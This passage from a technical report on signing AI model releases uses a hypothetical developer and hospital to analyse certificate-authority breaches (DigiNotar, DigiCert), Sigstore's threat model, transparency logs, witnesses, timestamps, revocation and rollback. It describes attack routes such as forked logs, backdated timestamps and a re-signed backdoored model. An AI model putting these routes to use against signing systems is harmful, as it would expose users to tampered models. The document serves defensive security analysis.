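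The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, and it looks low for mistakes of every kind. It would produce about one incident per decade, but Fina, IdenTrust (in November 2024, according to Cloudflare) and DigiCert all issued unauthorised certificates between February 2024 and April 2026. Nobody has good figures for deliberate attacks on one chosen name.

The authorities are also unequal. If 99 of them had a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent and the last had 5 per cent, the total risk would be 5.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the one weak authority. Whether the authorities fail independently matters less than it might seem. If several tend to fail together, for instance because they share a supplier, the chance of at least one failure is lower than 9.5 per cent, but a failure tends to involve more of them.

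When verifying with certificates, the hospital can avoid the long list by supplying only Beech's root certificate. In the example, this cuts its yearly risk from 9.5 to 0.1 per cent.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed how an intruder took it over:

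- On 17 June 2011 he broke into web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network.
- On 1 July he reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers. It had no direct connection to the internet, so he tunnelled through machines that he already controlled.
- On 10 July he issued his first false certificate.
- On 19 July DigiNotar noticed. A daily test compared the certificates issued with the company's own records, but it had stopped working. When it ran again, it found certificates that nobody had ordered.
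- On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google forum why his browser was warning him about Google's certificate.

The false certificates therefore went unnoticed inside the company for nine days, and the public heard nothing for 49 days. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found in July and believed it had contained the incident, but it missed a certificate covering Google's sites. An attacker used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses, which they call a very rough approximation of the number of users. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

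The user saw a warning because Chrome also checked the certificate against those it expected for Google's own sites. A browser that only checked whether the chain led to a trusted root would have accepted the certificate.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a highly secured room, and staff switched on each key with a smartcard. Log entries show that some servers were signing routine lists automatically, so their keys were switched on. An intruder could potentially request signatures without taking the keys, as the intruders at Adobe could.

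He also had full administrative rights on the servers, which stored their own logs, and he tampered with those logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but warn that the list is incomplete. DigiNotar's software may even have been able to make a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. Because nobody could separate the good certificates from the bad, the Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting the whole company. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

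If Alder had been a DigiNotar customer, its genuine signatures would have stopped passing verification too. When an authority fails, strangers can sign in its honest customers' names, and verifiers then reject the customers' own signatures.

### DigiCert, 2026

The false certificates from DigiCert in April 2026 are closer to model signing, because they were for signing software. They were also "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority checks the applicant more strictly.

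*DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises DigiCert's incident report. On 2 April an attacker posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support staff by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot. It contained a Windows screensaver file, which can run any program. DigiCert's security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer.

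Support analysts could view a customer's account much as the customer saw it. They could not place or manage orders, but they could see initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but the customer had not yet collected. Anyone with such a code could collect the certificate. The attacker collected 27 certificates in the names of real customers and used certificates from this set to sign malware.

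DigiCert had vetted the right companies and then given their certificates to someone else, so stricter identity checks on applicants would not have helped. If Alder had ordered a certificate that week and been slow to collect it, the attacker could have signed models as Alder without accessing Alder's systems.

DigiCert cleaned the first infected computer on 3 April and considered the matter closed. A second analyst's computer, whose security software was missing or not reporting, stayed infected. From 5 April, outsiders reported malware signed with DigiCert certificates, but staff first handled these as ordinary abuse reports. They reopened the investigation on 14 April and finished revoking certificates on 17 April, 60 in all, including 33 as a precaution. DigiCert called itself lucky that a researcher had persisted, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver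 file* (2026).

In a May notice, DigiCert (2026) described the certificates as "quickly revoked". It did revoke each one within 24 hours of identifying it, but it took nine days from the first outside report to understand what was happening.

Certificate authorities can also fail without being broken into. SecurityWeek's *SSL.com Scrambles to Patch Certificate Issuance Vulnerability* describes a fault in SSL.com's automated test of who controls a website. A researcher used the fault to get a certificate for aliyun.com, which belongs to Alibaba Cloud.

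### Four ways to obtain a root

Alder does not have to use a commercial authority. The specification permits several arrangements, which differ in whom the hospital trusts and how it gets its first copy of the root.

| Arrangement | Whom the hospital trusts to identify Alder | How the hospital first gets the root |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | The authority and everyone who issues under its root | With the operating system, or from the authority |
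| Alder's private root | The people at Alder who control the root key | From Alder |
| Self-signed certificate | The people at Alder who control the signing key | From Alder, and again for each new key |
| Public Sigstore | Fulcio, Alder's identity provider and the holders of Sigstore's root keys | With the verification software |

**A public authority** suits a developer whose users are strangers, because those users may already have its root certificate. But the company that maintains their operating system controls that copy. In spring 2026 Microsoft's Defender antivirus program mistook genuine DigiCert roots for malware and deleted them from some Windows machines. Until Microsoft corrected the error, a program on those machines that relied on Windows' list of roots would have had no basis for accepting certificates under the deleted ones. The hospital still has to insist on Alder's name,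 because Beech has other customers (Assumption 6).

**A private root** removes outsiders from the chain. Alder creates a root key, keeps it offline and uses it to certify the keys that sign releases. Strangers can't buy a certificate under this root, and a break-in at Beech doesn't affect it.

The difficulty is getting the root to the hospital. If someone there downloads it from Alder's website, the browser authenticates the site by checking a certificate from a public authority, so the hospital still relies on the long list of web authorities, though only for that download. It can avoid this by comparing the root's hash with one printed in a contract or read out over the telephone. That is reasonable for a hospital that deals directly with Alder, but Alder cannot do this for everyone who downloads its model from a public hub.

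**A self-signed certificate** has no authority above it. Partisia's digital-credentials documentation, *Signing Certificates*, explains that such a certificate proves its maker holds a key but does not connect the key to anything a third party already trusts. An impostor can make one with Alder's name in a few seconds.

Self-signed certificates are harder to replace safely than signing keys under a private root. If Alder replaces a signing key under a private root, the hospital's copy of the root still works, but if it replaces a self-signed certificate, every user has to get the new one through a trustworthy channel, and an attacker can announce a fake replacement. Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

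**Sigstore** replaces the long list with one authority, Fulcio. Alder only needs to tell its users which identity to expect. The first copy of Sigstore's root comes with the verification software, which Python users normally install from the public package index PyPI. The software then fetches newer versions of the root itself. So when the hospital first installs the software, it is trusting PyPI and the package's publishers as well as Sigstore.

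Sigstore's maintainers decide which identity providers the public service accepts. The consultancy Improving points out that many organisations run their own copy of Fulcio so that they can make this choice. The signing library supports private copies, but organisations that use them again face the problem of delivering the root. In one such installation, Petrov (2026) found that every machine that checks signatures needs a file of trusted keys, and that distributing it by hand is inconvenient because the keys will change.

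For most public releases, Sigstore is probably the better choice, because a user who trusts one certificate authority and one login service relies on fewer parties than a user who trusts a hundred root authorities. The drawback is that the users of every signer on the public service depend on the same certificate authority, Fulcio.

### What an attacker gains from Sigstore's parts

Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. The entries that concern this assumption differ mainly in how many names the attacker could sign under.

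| Part the attacker controls | Whose signatures he can imitate | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| One user account | That account's | The identity provider, if it has a recovery procedure |
| An identity provider | Everyone who logs in through that provider | The provider |
| Fulcio | Anyone's, at any provider | The holders of Sigstore's root keys |
| Sigstore's root of trust | Anyone's, and he can replace Sigstore's other services too | Nobody who lacks control of the root |

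An attacker who controls just the account releases@alder.example can sign only as Alder. Sigstore does not handle stolen accounts itself, but it recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second factor, preferably a hardware key rather than a text message. OpenID Connect, the login protocol, does not report to Fulcio whether an account has a second factor. The hospital cannot check this either, so it has to take Alder's word.

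An attacker who controls an identity provider can produce valid tokens for all its users. A stolen key like the one taken from Microsoft may be enough to get a certificate in a user's name, because Fulcio treats a valid token from an accepted provider as proof of identity. The hospital still has some protection, because it specifies the provider as well as the address. If Alder logs in through Google, a certificate obtained with a forged GitHub login names the wrong provider and fails verification.

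That protection fails if an attacker controls Fulcio, because Fulcio writes both the identity and the provider into the certificate. The attacker can write "releases@alder.example, confirmed by Google" even though nobody logged in. A thief who copies Fulcio's signing key can do the same without breaking into its servers. Sigstore can recover by using its root to withdraw trust in the old Fulcio key, which takes effect as users' software fetches the new list of trusted keys. Alder might also notice a false certificate in the public log (Assumption 5).

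The root of trust is a signed file that lists the keys verifiers use for Fulcio, Rekor and the other services. An attacker who controls it can list his own keys instead. He still has to get the false file to the hospital, for example by intercepting its connection to Sigstore's update server. He can then supply the authority, the log and the signature himself, and the hospital's program will find that they all agree. According to Sigstore, monitors may detect this, but the project's administrators cannot recover without regaining control of the root.

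### Three of five key holders

Sigstore therefore doesn't let any single person change the root. Five people from different companies and universities each hold a key, and any change to the main trusted keys needs signatures from at least three of them. The five created the root at a public ceremony in 2021. One of them was the researcher Santiago Torres-Arias, as *signing is for the bad days* (2026) reports.

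The rules come from The Update Framework, a published design for distributing software securely. An update works like this:

1. Sigstore's maintainers prepare a new version of the file, for example with a new key for Fulcio.
2. At least three holders sign it with keys that they keep offline.
3. The hospital's program downloads the file and counts the valid signatures from different holders, using the five public keys it already has.
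4. With three or more it adopts the new version. With two it keeps the old one.

If the update replaces the holders' own keys, the file needs three signatures from the old group and three from the new one. The program also detects if an attacker keeps sending it an outdated file, because each version has an expiry date.

Requiring three of the five keys protects against loss as well as theft. If two holders lose their keys or refuse to sign, the other three can still repair the system. If all five had to sign, one lost key would prevent any further change.

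Suppose that each key has a 1 per cent chance of compromise over some period and that the five are independent. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all of them, so the chance that an attacker gets at least three is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about 1 in 100,000. A single key would be a thousand times as risky.

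This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the keys are compromised independently. A single weakness could expose at least three keys at once, for example if the holders use the same model of hardware key with the same flaw, or the same faulty signing program. An attacker might also put his own keys in the new file before any of the holders sees it. If they sign it without examining it closely, he gets three genuine signatures without stealing anything.

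If s is the chance of such a shared failure, the total is s + (1 − s) × 0.00000985.

| Chance of a shared failure | Total chance of compromise |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 990 |

In the last row, nearly all the risk comes from the shared weakness, so the calculation with five separate keys hardly affects the total. Nobody can measure a shared risk as small as 1 in 100,000, so nobody can justify the headline figure.

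The intruder at DigiNotar took over all eight servers that managed certificate authorities, because they sat in the same part of the same network. If each server had carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of losing all eight would have been 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). At DigiCert, the 60 revoked certificates came from four issuing authorities, including ones called GoGetSSL and Verokey. The attacker reached them all through one support portal, so choosing one of those names over another would not have made a customer safer.

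Sigstore spreads its five key holders across organisations and places, which guards against a burglary, a dishonest employer or one country's courts. It protects less against flaws in equipment or software that the holders share, though it is still far better than a single key. The 1 per cent figures leave out anything the holders have in common, so a sensible assessment would look for it.

### Who can check

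The hospital can check that the chain of certificates is intact and ends at a root it has accepted, but not whether the authority correctly identified Alder. A false certificate from an accepted authority passes the same tests as a genuine one, so the hospital takes this assumption on trust when it verifies the signature. It can reduce how much it takes on trust by accepting one root instead of a hundred and by confirming that root with Alder once through a separate channel.

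Alder is better placed, since it knows which certificates it requested and would recognise a false one at once. But it may not see the false certificate, because the attacker has no reason to show it to Alder. If the authority records its certificates in a public log, someone who checks the log can detect the false one later (Assumption 5). Without such a log, Alder may hear about it only after someone finds it on a malicious file, as outsiders did in the DigiCert case.

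An authority can compare the certificates it has issued with the orders it has approved. At DigiNotar, this check exposed the intruder on the day the check resumed working. It would not by itself have exposed the thefts at DigiCert, because every certificate there matched an approved order. A clean result is weak evidence if an intruder has controlled the records, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues refused to infer from missing log entries that nothing had happened.

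Companies that maintain root stores can investigate an authority and remove it. Microsoft began blocking Fina's certificates within hours of Cloudflare's report in September 2025. Outsiders can also audit Sigstore's root, because its files are public and anyone can count the signatures on each version, but they cannot see whether somebody has copied one of the five keys.

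## Assumption 5: misuse is noticed, dated and revoked

Suppose a backdoored model is on a download site with a valid signature in Alder's name, because a thief used releases@alder.example to sign it or an authority gave a stranger a certificate in that name. Alder can limit the harm only if it learns that the signature exists, works out which of its other signatures are safe to keep, and gets its users to stop accepting the bad one.

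### How a log proves what it contains

Sigstore runs two transparency logs. One holds every certificate that Fulcio issues. The other, Rekor, holds an entry for each signature, with the certificate and the hash of the signed content. Both arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that *Sentry* uses for hashing weights, so that an operator cannot quietly delete an entry.

In a log with eight entries, for example, the log's software hashes each entry, giving h₁ to h₈. It hashes those results in pairs, giving h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and hashes these in pairs again, giving h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈. It then hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed statement called a checkpoint.

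To prove that Alder's signature is entry 3, the log supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The hospital's program hashes the entry itself to get h₃ and computes

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄),
h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄),
root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈).

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the tree. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, an attacker would have to find a collision in the hash function (Assumption 1).

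Eight entries need three hashes because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion entries, about 2³⁰, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The proof fits easily in `model.sig`, and the hospital can check it without downloading the log.

A similar calculation shows that nobody has rewritten the log's history. Suppose a monitor saved the checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the monitor computes

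old root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆),
new root = H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)).

If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If somebody had changed entry 2 between versions, h₁₂₃₄ would be different and no set of hashes would match both roots.

Web browsers rely on a weaker assurance, a certificate log's signed promise to add each new certificate, typically within 24 hours. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no browser that checks whether the log kept its promise, because asking for a proof takes time and reveals to the log's operator which sites the user visits. A dishonest operator can therefore sign the promise and never add the certificate. The certificate in Alder's `model.sig` contains such a promise from Fulcio's log, while the Rekor entry can come with a full proof. Alder should watch both logs, since a certificate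 missing from one may appear in the other.

### A log prevents nothing by itself

Suppose the thief signs his model at 02:00. Fulcio issues a certificate for releases@alder.example and adds it to the certificate log, and Rekor records the signature. At 02:05 the hospital downloads the model. The certificate is genuine and the log proofs are correct, so the program accepts the model. Sigstore has worked as designed, and only Alder knows that it released nothing that night.

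If a company checks its signature log, it can find out that an insider with the right login has released a model in its name, but the log cannot prevent the release. Sigstore overstated this benefit when it announced version 1.0 of the model-signing library, writing that logging signatures helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider cannot release models in the company's name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) more accurately says that an entry is not trustworthy just because it is in the log, and that a log nobody monitors loses much of its value.

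A monitor for Alder has to do the following every hour or so:

1. Fetch the latest checkpoint and check that it is consistent with the previous one.
2. Read the new entries and pick out those with Alder's identity in the certificate.
3. Compare them with Alder's own list of releases and alert an employee to any that don't match.

Sigstore supplies a program for this, rekor-monitor, which can run as a scheduled job on GitHub. According to Sigstore's documentation, the program finds identities only in Rekor entries for plain signed files. That would exclude model signatures, which come in envelopes and have had a separate entry type. The documentation is probably out of date, because Trail of Bits has since improved the program and uses signed statements about Python packages as its example, which also come in envelopes. Alder can check by signing a harmless test file and seeing whether the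 alert arrives.

The monitor also has to cover every identity that verifiers accept. According to the same documentation, it matches exact text. If the hospital accepts any workflow in Alder's GitHub account while Alder watches only its release workflow, a thief can sign from a different workflow without triggering an alert.

Even a perfect monitor would miss the attack in which malicious code alters a weight file inside Alder's own release job (Assumption 3).

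### How many signers watch, and how well

Nobody appears to have published a count of Sigstore signers who monitor their names, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. Rekor has accepted entries since 2021, yet in December 2025 Trail of Bits was still getting rekor-monitor ready for production use, with funding from OpenSSF. Trail of Bits described a possible next step, a hosted service where signers could subscribe to alerts through a web form. Until such a service exists, each signer has to set up and maintain a monitor. TanStack learned of the attack on its packages from an outside researcher, not from an alarm.

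Looking up entries by hand may also get harder. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 of Rekor drops the old search index, and Sigstore plans to replace it with a separate search service.

The evidence on how reliable monitors are is better for web certificates, where several companies offer searches of the logs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, tested five of these services on 6,000 websites in October 2018. None returned all the certificates for every site, and for some sites even the combined results were probably incomplete. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, reported that 12.6 to 52.3 per cent of relevant certificates were missing from the results.

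Sun and colleagues then built a tool that sends the same query to several monitors and compares the answers. In a 52-day trial in early 2020, it found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One search service treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, although case doesn't matter in domain names. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for a famous site's domain name in mixed case, and the site's owner would not have found it by searching in lowercase.

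These results are old, and the researchers reported the faults to the companies, so today's services may be better. In these tests the logs contained the certificates, but the search services failed to return them. Website owners would have struggled to do without the services, because following even the minimum set of logs meant downloading about 28 GB a day in 2018. Alder has only Sigstore's logs to follow, so running its own monitor is more realistic.

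If Alder uses an outside service, it has to trust that the service leaves nothing out. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes an extension that lets a subscriber verify that the notifications are correct. Sigstore plans a search service built on a verifiable index, which would serve the same purpose.

### Two histories from one log

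Alder's monitor can work correctly and still miss the thief's entry if the log's operator, or someone who has broken into the log, shows Alder a different version from the one the hospital sees. That person keeps two trees that are identical up to entry 1,000. Entry 1,001 is the false signature in Alder's name in the hospital's tree and something harmless in Alder's. Both trees then grow normally.

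The hospital's proof that the false signature is in the log is correct for the tree the hospital sees. Alder's check that nobody has rewritten the log also succeeds, because it compares Alder's version only with earlier copies of the same version. The two trees have different roots, so Alder and the hospital would discover the fraud if they compared checkpoints, but they have no routine reason to do so.

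Sigstore's threat model lists what an attacker gains by taking over the logs. It assumes that several monitors exist and compare checkpoints with one another, and it counts the monitors as compromised only if the attacker controls all of them.

| What the attacker controls | What he can do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fulcio's certificate log | Deny that a certificate is in the log, show users different versions, block new certificates | Monitors of that log |
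| Rekor | Change a signature's time so that an expired certificate looks valid, deny that genuine signatures exist | Monitors, if he deletes entries or shows different versions |
| Fulcio and its certificate log | Issue certificates in any name and rewrite the times of old ones | Monitors of the certificate log |
| Either log and all its monitors | The same as with the log alone | Nobody who relies on those monitors |
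| The monitors alone | Raise false alarms | Sigstore's administrators, who check reports by hand |

An attacker who controlled Rekor and all its monitors could alter old entries without anyone reporting it. Sigstore warns that recovery might then require developers to sign everything again, because nobody could trust the earlier timestamps.

Treitz's analysis of web certificates reached a related result. It used Tamarin, a program that searches a simplified description of a protocol for every possible attack, assuming that the cryptography itself is unbreakable. The ordinary system of logs and monitors could identify whoever had misbehaved only if the log was honest. That requirement disappeared when a separate party checked whether the log had kept its promises, as Google does for a random selection of certificates from Chrome users who opt in. Comparing checkpoints alone was not enough.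 (Such comparisons expose two conflicting versions, but not an entry that the log promised to add and then left out of every version.)

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's checkpoints. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. If the hospital's program requires signatures from enough witnesses, an attacker can't show the program a private version of the log unless those witnesses sign that version too.

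Suppose there are M witnesses, and the hospital and Alder's monitor both require N signatures on every checkpoint. Two conflicting versions need 2N signatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Raising N makes the attack harder, but it also means that fewer absent witnesses are enough to halt the log.

| Signatures required, out of 15 witnesses | Witnesses who must cheat | Witnesses who can be offline |
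|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |

Witnesses don't check whether Alder made the signatures in the log. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list explains that someone can detect an unauthorised signature only if it appears in the version of the log that the monitor sees. Witnesses make sure that it does, but the monitor still has to recognise it as unauthorised.

Fifteen witness devices already exist. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, trusted custodians look after them, but one team, Google's TrustFabric, operates the network, so trust in all the devices depends on that team's reputation alone. One faulty update could affect every device, a weakness like the one in Sigstore's five root keys. Google also runs witnesses in its own cloud, but lists them for testing and trial use and is still preparing one for production. Other operators,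 such as Geomys and IPng Networks, run test witnesses as well.

Alder's users get little from this so far. When Sigstore released version 2 of Rekor, it said it would soon build witnessing into the log. NVIDIA, which uses version 2 for one of its projects, now lists integrated witnessing among that version's features. But Sigstore has since decided to keep its public service on version 1 by default "for the foreseeable future". Moving to version 2 would break older software, and the later move to post-quantum signatures would break it again. The steps Sigstore sets out for its verification program also don't include counting witnesses' signatures.

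Other designs require more of the log from the start. Sigsum (2022), another logging project, aims to make every signature a user accepts visible to anyone who inspects the log, even if an attacker controls the signer's key, the log's key and some of the witnesses.

A verifier could instead require entries from two separate logs, so that one compromised log is not enough to pass the check. This too depends on the program counting correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a fault in Sigstore's Go library, which counted entries instead of logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. Version 1.2.0 fixed the fault in July.

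### Why a signature needs a date

The hospital may check a model years after Alder's short-lived certificate has expired, so its program needs the signing date. It can't rely on the signer for this, because the signer could write down any date.

A timestamp authority solves this problem as follows:

1. Alder's program signs the manifest and sends a hash of the signature to the authority.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together.
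3. The hospital's program checks the authority's signature and confirms that the time falls between the start and end of the certificate's validity.

The timestamp proves that Alder's signature existed at that time, provided the signature fits only one manifest, which was not the case under the degenerate Ed25519 key. Sigstore's *Timestamps* compares this with the older practice, in which a developer holds a certificate for months or years and re-signs files when the certificate expires.

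The source of the time depends on the Rekor version. Version 1 takes the time from the server's own clock and signs it. *Timestamps* explains that someone who controls Rekor could change this time without detection, because it is not part of the Merkle tree. Sigstore's older security page, last updated in 2022, says that nobody can tamper with Rekor's timestamps afterwards. *Timestamps* is more credible because it is newer and more specific, and describes how the software stores the time. Version 2 provides no time, so the signing program gets one from a separate authority. Several organisations run such authorities, including GitHub and DigiCert.

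Suppose Alder signs a model on 1 March with a certificate valid from 10:00 to 10:10. At 10:05 a thief uses malware to copy the disposable key, and a month later he signs a backdoored model with it. An honest timestamp authority dates the signature 1 April, and the hospital rejects the model because the certificate had expired by then. If the thief controls the source of the time, he can backdate the signature to 10:07 on 1 March, and the hospital accepts the model.

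A false clock can make a discarded key useful again, although it does not let anyone produce a valid signature without a key. It can also make a genuine signature look as if Alder made it after the certificate expired, if the false time is too late.

Alder can reduce the risk by getting times from both Rekor and a separate authority, but the hospital has to require both. If it accepts either one alone, the thief will include only the time he controls.

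Timestamps can also become unreliable if someone breaks the algorithm behind the authority's signature. Before that happens, Alder can ask a second authority, with a stronger algorithm, to stamp the old signature and the old timestamp together. The new stamp will still prove that both existed before the break. A saved copy of an old log checkpoint also helps, because the proof that an entry was in the tree depends only on the hash function. That proof survives an attack on elliptic curves, as long as people agree on when the checkpoint was saved.

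### A theft without a date

If Alder signs with a long-lived key and a thief copies it, Alder has to choose a cut-off date. Users keep accepting signatures from before the cut-off and reject later ones. Suppose Alder knows from its records that the theft happened between 1 March and 15 June, and that all signatures have trustworthy timestamps.

| Signature | Cut-off on 1 March | Cut-off on 15 June |
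|---|---|---|
| Alder's release, 10 January | Accept | Accept |
| Alder's release, 10 April | Reject | Accept |
| Thief's backdoored model, 20 May | Reject | Accept |
| Alder's release, 10 July | Reject | Reject |

The early date is the right choice. Alder can repair the damage to its April and July releases by checking the stored manifests against its own records and signing them with a new key, but it can't undo the hospital's use of the backdoored model. Users will have to fetch new signature files, or their checks will fail. OpenAI waited 38 days to fully revoke a certificate, partly because revocation would have blocked its genuine older apps.

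If Alder can't tell when the theft happened, the only safe cut-off is the day it created the key, and it has to sign every release again. Even a well-staffed investigation may leave the date of the theft uncertain, as Microsoft's did.

A cut-off date works only if the signatures have trustworthy timestamps. A signature file from the certificate route contains just the public key or the certificate chain, with no such timestamp, so the hospital can't tell an old genuine signature from one that the thief made yesterday. Unless Alder has arranged timestamps separately, it has to withdraw every signature it made with that key at once.

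### Following a revocation to Alder's users

On the certificate route, Alder asks its authority to revoke the certificate, and the authority puts it on a public list. The hospital's program has to check that list, because following the chain of certificates up to a trusted root does not reveal a revocation.

On the login route there is no certificate to revoke, because it has already expired. Sigstore chose short-lived certificates partly for this reason. But the thief's signature, made within the ten minutes, stays valid indefinitely, and Alder can't delete its entry from the log. So Alder has to publish the hash of the bad manifest, and users have to refuse it. Sigstore leaves this to each verifier's policy, and suggests that a small organisation could keep a blocklist of revoked files.

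Alder should not sign its list of withdrawn models with the login that the thief used. If it did, the thief could publish a competing list that clears his own model or withdraws all of Alder's genuine ones.

Suppose Alder publishes a withdrawal on 1 June for a model that several people already have.

| Where the copy is | Does the signature still verify? | Does Alder's list catch it? |
|---|---|---|
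| On the hospital's server | Yes | Yes, if the program consults the list again after the download |
| On a computer without internet access | Yes | Only if someone carries a current list to it |
| On a mirror site | Yes | Yes, if users get the list from Alder and not from the mirror |
| Inside a fine-tuned derivative | No, because the weights have changed | No, because the hashes are different |

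The hospital's own server is the easiest case, but even there the program may have checked the signature only once, in March. If the model has been running in memory for weeks, somebody has to stop it and load a replacement.

A mirror may keep offering the model after the original hub has removed it. The mirror's copy of `model.sig` is genuine, so checking the signature alone gives users no warning.

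A fine-tuned derivative is a model that someone made by training Alder's model further on their own data. It may keep the backdoor, but its files share no hash with the withdrawn release, and its maker may have signed it under another name. The derivative's users will learn of Alder's withdrawal only if the maker recorded which signed model it came from and somebody follows the link. If the maker published no such record, Alder may not know the derivative exists.

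A verification program also needs a rule for what happens when it can't get the list. Web browsers usually accept the certificate anyway, which engineers call a soft fail. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, calls revocation on the web effectively broken, partly because browsers with this rule routinely accept revoked certificates. If the hospital's program follows the same rule, an attacker who controls the hospital's connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the list.

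The Go programming language's tools check downloaded code against a public database of hashes, often through an intermediary called a proxy. OSV's *GO-2026-4984* explains that the tools treated a download as checked even if the reply contained no entry for it. The database's signatures stopped a dishonest proxy from changing a hash, but the proxy could leave the hash out.

### Old models passed off as current

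A model may need replacing even if nobody has misused a key. Suppose Alder releases version 1 in January, discovers that it gives dangerous dosing advice, and releases a corrected version 2 in May. In June an attacker who controls a mirror offers version 1, with its original `model.sig`, as the latest release.

The hospital's program accepts version 1 because Alder signed it, the hashes match, the timestamp is true and the log entry is genuine. The manifest lists files and hashes but doesn't show whether a newer release exists. The hospital could notice that the signature dates from January, but it would see no problem unless it knew about the May release. Modelstamp accepted the same kind of swap in Dhekne's tests.

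The usual defence is a small signed list with an expiry date. Each day Alder publishes a list naming the current release and its manifest's hash. The list has a version number, which rises each time, and expires after seven days. The hospital's program

- rejects a list with a wrong signature,
- rejects a list with a lower version number than the last one it accepted,
- rejects a list that has expired, and
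- loads only the release that the list names.

An attacker can still hold back new lists and keep showing the hospital an old one, but for seven days at most. A first-time user has no earlier version number to compare against, so the expiry date is their only protection. The program also needs a correct clock, since an attacker who can set it back can make an expired list pass as current.

Shortening the period gives the attacker less time but makes users depend more on Alder's publishing system. If that system is down for longer than a list stays valid, every user's program stops accepting Alder's current model. An offline hospital has the same problem if nobody brings in a new list before the old one expires. If clinicians depend on the model, the hospital's staff might sensibly have an expired list raise an alarm without stopping a running model, and require a current list only for new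 installations.

Signing a list every day also requires a key that is available every day, which is easier to steal. The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its keys, therefore divides the work between online and offline keys. It uses a key on an online server to confirm frequently which list is current, and offline keys to control the contents of the list and the choice of other keys. Someone who steals the online key can keep an old list looking current, but can't add a model to it.

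Sigstore uses expiry dates in this way for its own keys, and if it withdraws a stolen key, it can record when the theft happened so that earlier signatures remain valid. Those protections cover Fulcio's and Rekor's keys, not Alder's models. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* says The Update Framework is designed to protect against attackers who may control every online server and key, but that developers typically have to manage their own keys to use it. A proposal to combine Sigstore with The Update Framework would let developers sign such lists using their Sigstore login. Until model hubs offer something like this, Alder would have to run its own list and persuade users to check it.

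### Who can check

**Noticing.** The hospital can check immediately that a signature is in the log, and it could count witnesses' signatures if its program and the log supported them. It can't see whether anyone at Alder reads the alerts, but it can ask Alder for the monitor's settings and the results of a recent test. Alder can usually detect a false signature within an hour or so if its monitor is running. Outsiders can help by comparing checkpoints and running their own monitors, but they don't know which releases Alder intended.

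**Dating.** The hospital can immediately check whether the stated time falls within the certificate's validity period, but it has to trust whoever supplied the time. A false date in Rekor may be detectable, because each entry has a fixed position in the log. If an entry dated 1 March is number 900 million, and someone saved a checkpoint from 2 March with only 800 million entries, the entry was added after that checkpoint and its date is false. Only Alder can investigate when somebody stole its key, and outsiders have to accept its conclusion.

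**Revoking.** If Alder publishes its list of withdrawn models with an expiry date, the hospital can check that its copy is authentic and recent. Without that date, the hospital can't tell whether its copy is current or an attacker has held back a newer one. Alder can confirm that it has published a withdrawal, but it can't count the offline copies, mirrors and derivatives that the withdrawal never reached.

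## Assumption 6: the verifier knows which signer to expect

The hospital can accept the wrong model if its software isn't configured to require Alder as the signer, even when nobody has stolen Alder's login, every certificate is genuine and Alder has nothing to revoke. An attacker can then sign the model under his own name, so he doesn't need a false certificate (Assumption 4).

### Identity and authority

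A signature made on the login route shows who signed, but the hospital also needs to know who has the right to sign this particular model. According to Sigstore, its signatures can show that they came from someone who controls a specific digital identity, but not whether the verifier should trust that identity.

Suppose Rowan, a stranger to both Alder and the hospital, does the following:

1. He downloads Alder's five files and plants a backdoor in `weights-2.safetensors`.
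2. He throws away Alder's `model.sig`, which no longer matches.
3. He logs in to his own Google account, rowan@rowan.example, and signs a manifest of the altered files.
4. He uploads the folder to a hub as "Alder's model, faster version".

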